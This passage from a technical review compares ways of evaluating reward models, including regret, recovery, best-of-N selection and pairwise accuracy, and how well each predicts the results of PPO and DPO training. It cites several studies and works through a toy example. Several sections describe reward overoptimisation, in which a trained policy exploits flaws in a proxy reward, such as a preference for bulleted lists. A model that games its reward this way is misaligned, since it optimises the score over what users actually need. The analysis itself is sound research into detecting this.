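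Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations for PPO to its less stable optimisation. In a separate test with the same reward models, a KL penalty of 0.05 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.484 to 0.669. But the PPO results are noisy. Without a penalty, the correlation was 0.484 in this test and 0.610 in the main experiment, although the set-up appears to be the same.

PPO also changes one set of weights for all prompts, so an error on one kind of prompt can affect the others. Best-of-N sampling chooses a response for each prompt separately. On mathematics prompts, accuracy correlated with the drop ratio at 0.610 under best-of-N but only 0.145 under PPO.

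### Bo5 against accuracy on the same responses

Wen and colleagues directly compared regret with accuracy in the same experiment. They collected five responses per prompt and calculated several measures from them, including Bo5, the per-prompt recovery with five candidates. The table shows how well each measure predicted the drop ratio, measured by Spearman correlation.

| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
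|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Bo5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Within-prompt Pearson correlation | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Within-prompt Kendall correlation | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |

Using five responses instead of two improved the prediction slightly, but Bo5 was not clearly better than accuracy on the same five responses. Bo5 was 0.010 better for best-of-N and 0.001 worse for PPO.

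The ± values are the spread over 64 random draws of the responses, so they don't include the uncertainty from having only ten reward models. Even if the 90 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.67 would have a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.77. The measures share the same reward models, so the differences between them are more certain than the individual correlations, but a difference of 0.01 is still too small to matter.

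Bo5 and accuracy probably did equally well because the reward models differ by random label flips, which mostly add noise. In the normal case, noise lowers accuracy and recovery together, so both measures rank the proxies in the same order and have the same Spearman correlation with any outcome. Regret could do better only if some proxies had rare errors at the top of the scale and others had errors further down.

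Neither measure did better, probably because of the gap between N = 5 and N = 1,280. The drop ratio under best-of-N is a form of recovery, so Bo5 was being used to predict the same quantity at a larger N, and the correlation was still only 0.67. Differences in averaging may account for part of the shortfall, but five candidates also show little about the proxies' errors on the responses they score highest, which are the ones picked from 1,280.

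The choice of responses mattered more than the choice of formula. Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs predicted the best-of-N results better than any measure on five responses, with a correlation of 0.753, but it predicted the PPO results less well, with a correlation of 0.610. When Wen and colleagues took all the test responses from a single language model, the model whose responses gave the best predictions also differed between best-of-N and PPO.

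| Source of the test pairs | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, the model they optimised | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |

Accuracy predicted PPO results best when it was measured on the policy's own responses. It also predicted them best when the better response in each pair came from near the top of the gold ranking and the worse one from the middle. PPO moves the policy towards highly rated responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. Regret is normally measured on the policy's own responses, which should help it predict PPO results, but a developer could get the same benefit by measuring accuracy on those responses.

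More responses per prompt also require more labeling. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. But for a fixed number of human comparisons, more responses per prompt helped best-of-N, with a benefit that shrank quickly, and gave no significant advantage for PPO.

### A measure of overoptimisation on mathematics problems

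Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested a relative of regret at a larger N. They took 14 openly available reward models, whose errors should be more varied than those from flipped labels. Two language models wrote up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. For each reward model, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve of Gao and colleagues twice, once to the gold reward of the picks and once to their proxy reward. They then calculated

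γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

They call γ the degree of overoptimisation, but Wen and colleagues use that name for a different ratio. A γ of 0 means gold and proxy rewards rise together. In the version described here, the gold reward is correctness.

The best candidate doesn't appear in γ, but in the normal case γ contains the same information as recovery. If proxy and gold rewards have the same spread, the pick gains σm_N in proxy reward and ρσm_N in gold reward. The area between the curves is then proportional to 1 − ρ and the area under the gold curve to ρ, so

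γ = (1 − ρ)/ρ = normalised regret / recovery

A recovery of 0.8 corresponds to a γ of 0.25, and a recovery of 0.5 to a γ of 1. This correspondence may not hold outside the normal case, because stretching the proxy scale unevenly changes γ but not regret.

γ strongly predicted the results of best-of-64 sampling. On the same 500 problems this is unsurprising, because both numbers describe how well the reward model selects answers to them. The PPO result is more informative. Kim and colleagues trained one language model with ten of the reward models and the other with nine, and γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the results (r² > 0.7). That corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.84, ignoring the sign, which is higher than any PPO correlation Wen and colleagues found. It is the best evidence so far that a measure like regret can predict training, although it comes from one subject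 with clear right answers.

Calculating γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needed fewer and would give the same ranking. They tried 16 designs. The table shows how closely six of them followed γ for one of the two language models.

| Test | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written right answer, one wrong answer from GPT-4 before alignment training | Right answer above the wrong one | 0.03 |
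| One right answer from GPT-4o, one wrong answer from a random model | Right answer above the wrong one | 0.82 |
| One right answer from GPT-4o, nine wrong answers from random models | Right answer above all nine | 0.94 |
| The same ten answers | Average over the nine pairs | 0.85 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from random models | All right answers above all wrong ones | 0.94 |
| The same six answers | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 |

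Scores on the first design, the mathematics part of RewardBench, had almost no relation to γ. One likely reason is that a reward model could often distinguish the two answers by style, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of solutions written by a language model.

Comparing the two designs with nine wrong answers effectively compares regret with pairwise accuracy. With one right answer among ten candidates, the stricter scoring is top-1 accuracy. Recovery only rescales top-1 accuracy, so it would have the same r² of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the average over pairs. The stricter scoring also predicted best-of-N results well but was relatively weak at predicting PPO results. Kim and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training signal, which depends more on consistent scores for many responses than on a perfect ranking.

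They also found that the designs that followed γ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design correlated with γ at nearly 0.9 but had an r² of 0.74 with the PPO results, while the best design exceeded 0.83. They interpret this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The difference could also be chance, because an r² of 0.74 from only ten reward models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.93.

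### Nine trained models and 12,190 human votes

The experiments above measured results with a reward model or an answer key, but Frick and colleagues used human judges. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the better response in each of a fixed set of pairs. Before this training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scoring response to a prompt, as the better one, with a response from a random position in its ranking, as the worse one.

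Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The table shows the models' scores, which have a margin of error of about 10 points, next to each reward model's average pairwise accuracy on right and wrong answers in five tests.

| Reward model | Arena score after training | Accuracy on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
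| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| No further training | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

For four of the nine reward models, the votes showed no detectable improvement. The best one raised the score by 38 points, which means people would prefer the trained model to the original about 55% of the time.

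Frick and colleagues compared the scores with many measures of the reward models. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. They reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome among these nine models. On the tests with right and wrong answers, accuracy also predicted the outcome better than the three summaries of the best-of-K curve.

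This tests regret, although it uses different terms. The error is average raw regret, and on any single test the end score ranks reward models in the same order as pooled recovery. The result is somewhat surprising because the better response in each training pair was a best-of-16 pick, so regret at N = 16 directly measures the quality of half the training data.

Frick and colleagues suggest that these summaries may matter less for DPO because it is off-policy, meaning that the training responses come from the original model and not from the policy as it changes. During training, the policy therefore never generates new responses that the reward model overrates. They expect the summaries to be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

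The gold reward may be another reason, since the best-of-K curves measured correctness while the voters used their own criteria. The experiment didn't measure regret with human ratings as the gold reward, so it can't show how well that would have predicted the votes.

Nine reward models are also too few to rank predictors reliably. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, and picking the measure with the highest correlation out of many overstates how well it predicts. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is about 0.6, but it falls to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

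Averages over categories of prompts can hide weaknesses that matter in training. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. The same approach would be easy to try with regret, by reporting it for each category and focusing mainly on the highest value.

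### Good at selection but bad at training

Malik and colleagues compared selection and training with many more reward models, and their results are the clearest evidence that success at best-of-N sampling doesn't guarantee success in training. For the selection test, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy therefore explained about three quarters of the variation in selection quality, and finding the rest requires measuring selection directly.

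They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before training, its average score on nine tasks was 54.1. The results fell into two groups:

- Reward models built from a closely related model and trained on similar prompts all worked about equally well, unless their benchmark scores were low. For scores from 49.8 to 68.5, the trained policies ended up close to 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained by DPO.
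- Reward models that didn't match the policy did much worse. Some of those with the highest scores on RewardBench 2 brought little or no improvement.

Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct were a poor match for the Tulu policy, even though the 8-billion-parameter versions of both were trained from the same Llama base model. Training a reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt, but less.

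Regret on samples would not have given much warning. The candidates in the selection test came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, and benchmark scores continued to track best-of-16 performance when they no longer tracked PPO. So at least some reward models were good at choosing among the policy's responses and bad at training it. (The two tests used different sets of tasks, but it seems unlikely that this explains the whole gap.)

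The narrow range of results in the first group may simply reflect which checkpoints were reported. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run over a variety of settings, so their scores would leave out any later decline from overoptimisation. A developer with a trusted test can also stop at the best checkpoint, but one without such a test may see larger differences between reward models.

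They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Why the same regret can lead to different policies

The sky example shows how reward models with equal regret can produce different policies. Suppose again that the language model writes only the four answers, each with a probability of 25%. If training maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

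original probability × exp(proxy reward)

The table compares the original proxy with two altered versions. One divides every reward by ten. The other gives the wrong answer, D, a reward of 2.0 instead of −0.3.

| Proxy | Recovery at N = 4 | Pairwise accuracy | Average gold reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 83% | 0.64 |
| All rewards divided by ten | 0.6 | 83% | 0.43 |
| Answer D raised to 2.0 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.40 |

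The average gold reward before training was 0.40. All three proxies pick answer C from the four candidates, so they have the same regret, but only the original proxy improves the policy much.

Raising D lowers accuracy because D now ranks above two better answers. A full regret curve would also show the problem, because recovery at N = 2 falls from 0.89 to about zero. This is a good reason to include small values of N in the curve, even if the developer plans to use the reward model only for training.

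Neither accuracy nor regret at any N detects the division by ten, because the order of the answers is unchanged. This is the weakness behind the proof by Razin and colleagues that even a perfectly accurate proxy can train a policy very slowly. The reason is visible in a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, which sets its probability. Increasing that number for response y changes the average reward at a rate of

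π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's current probability. If all likely responses have rewards close to the average, every one of these rates is close to zero. The sum of their squares can't exceed the variance of the reward under the policy, so low variance always means a weak training signal.

The variance of the proxy rewards depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that the same reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another, and they conclude that benchmarks that don't account for the language model are fundamentally limited. Their experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters. Measuring regret on the policy's own responses partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't capture the size of the proxy's score differences. A developer can calculate the variance from the same pool of responses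 without gold rewards. Many training programs rescale rewards automatically, which can correct a scale that is too small overall, as in the second row of the table, but not a wrong ranking.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026), however, questions whether high variance is what makes a reward model good for training. It argues that a reward model is oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses, and that the policy can learn to exploit these differences. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists slightly higher, and the original policy's responses are equally good with and without them. Choosing among these responses loses no gold reward, so regret is zero. But training reinforces the use of lists at every step, and the policy may eventually write them where they make the answer worse.

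One part of RewardBench 2 tests directly for this oversensitivity. It asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Malik and colleagues found that scores on this part correlated relatively weakly with the results of best-of-N sampling, as one would expect if oversensitivity does little harm there.

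Training can also take the policy beyond the responses in any test pool. Best-of-N sampling makes a response at most N times as likely, while PPO can make a response common even if the original model would almost never write it. A pool of a few hundred samples from the original model doesn't show how the reward model scores such responses.

A developer can check for this by drawing a new pool from an intermediate checkpoint and measuring regret again on the same prompts. The comparison should include raw regret and the available gain. Training often makes a policy's responses more alike, which reduces the available gain, so normalised regret can rise even if the reward model's picks lose no more gold reward than before.
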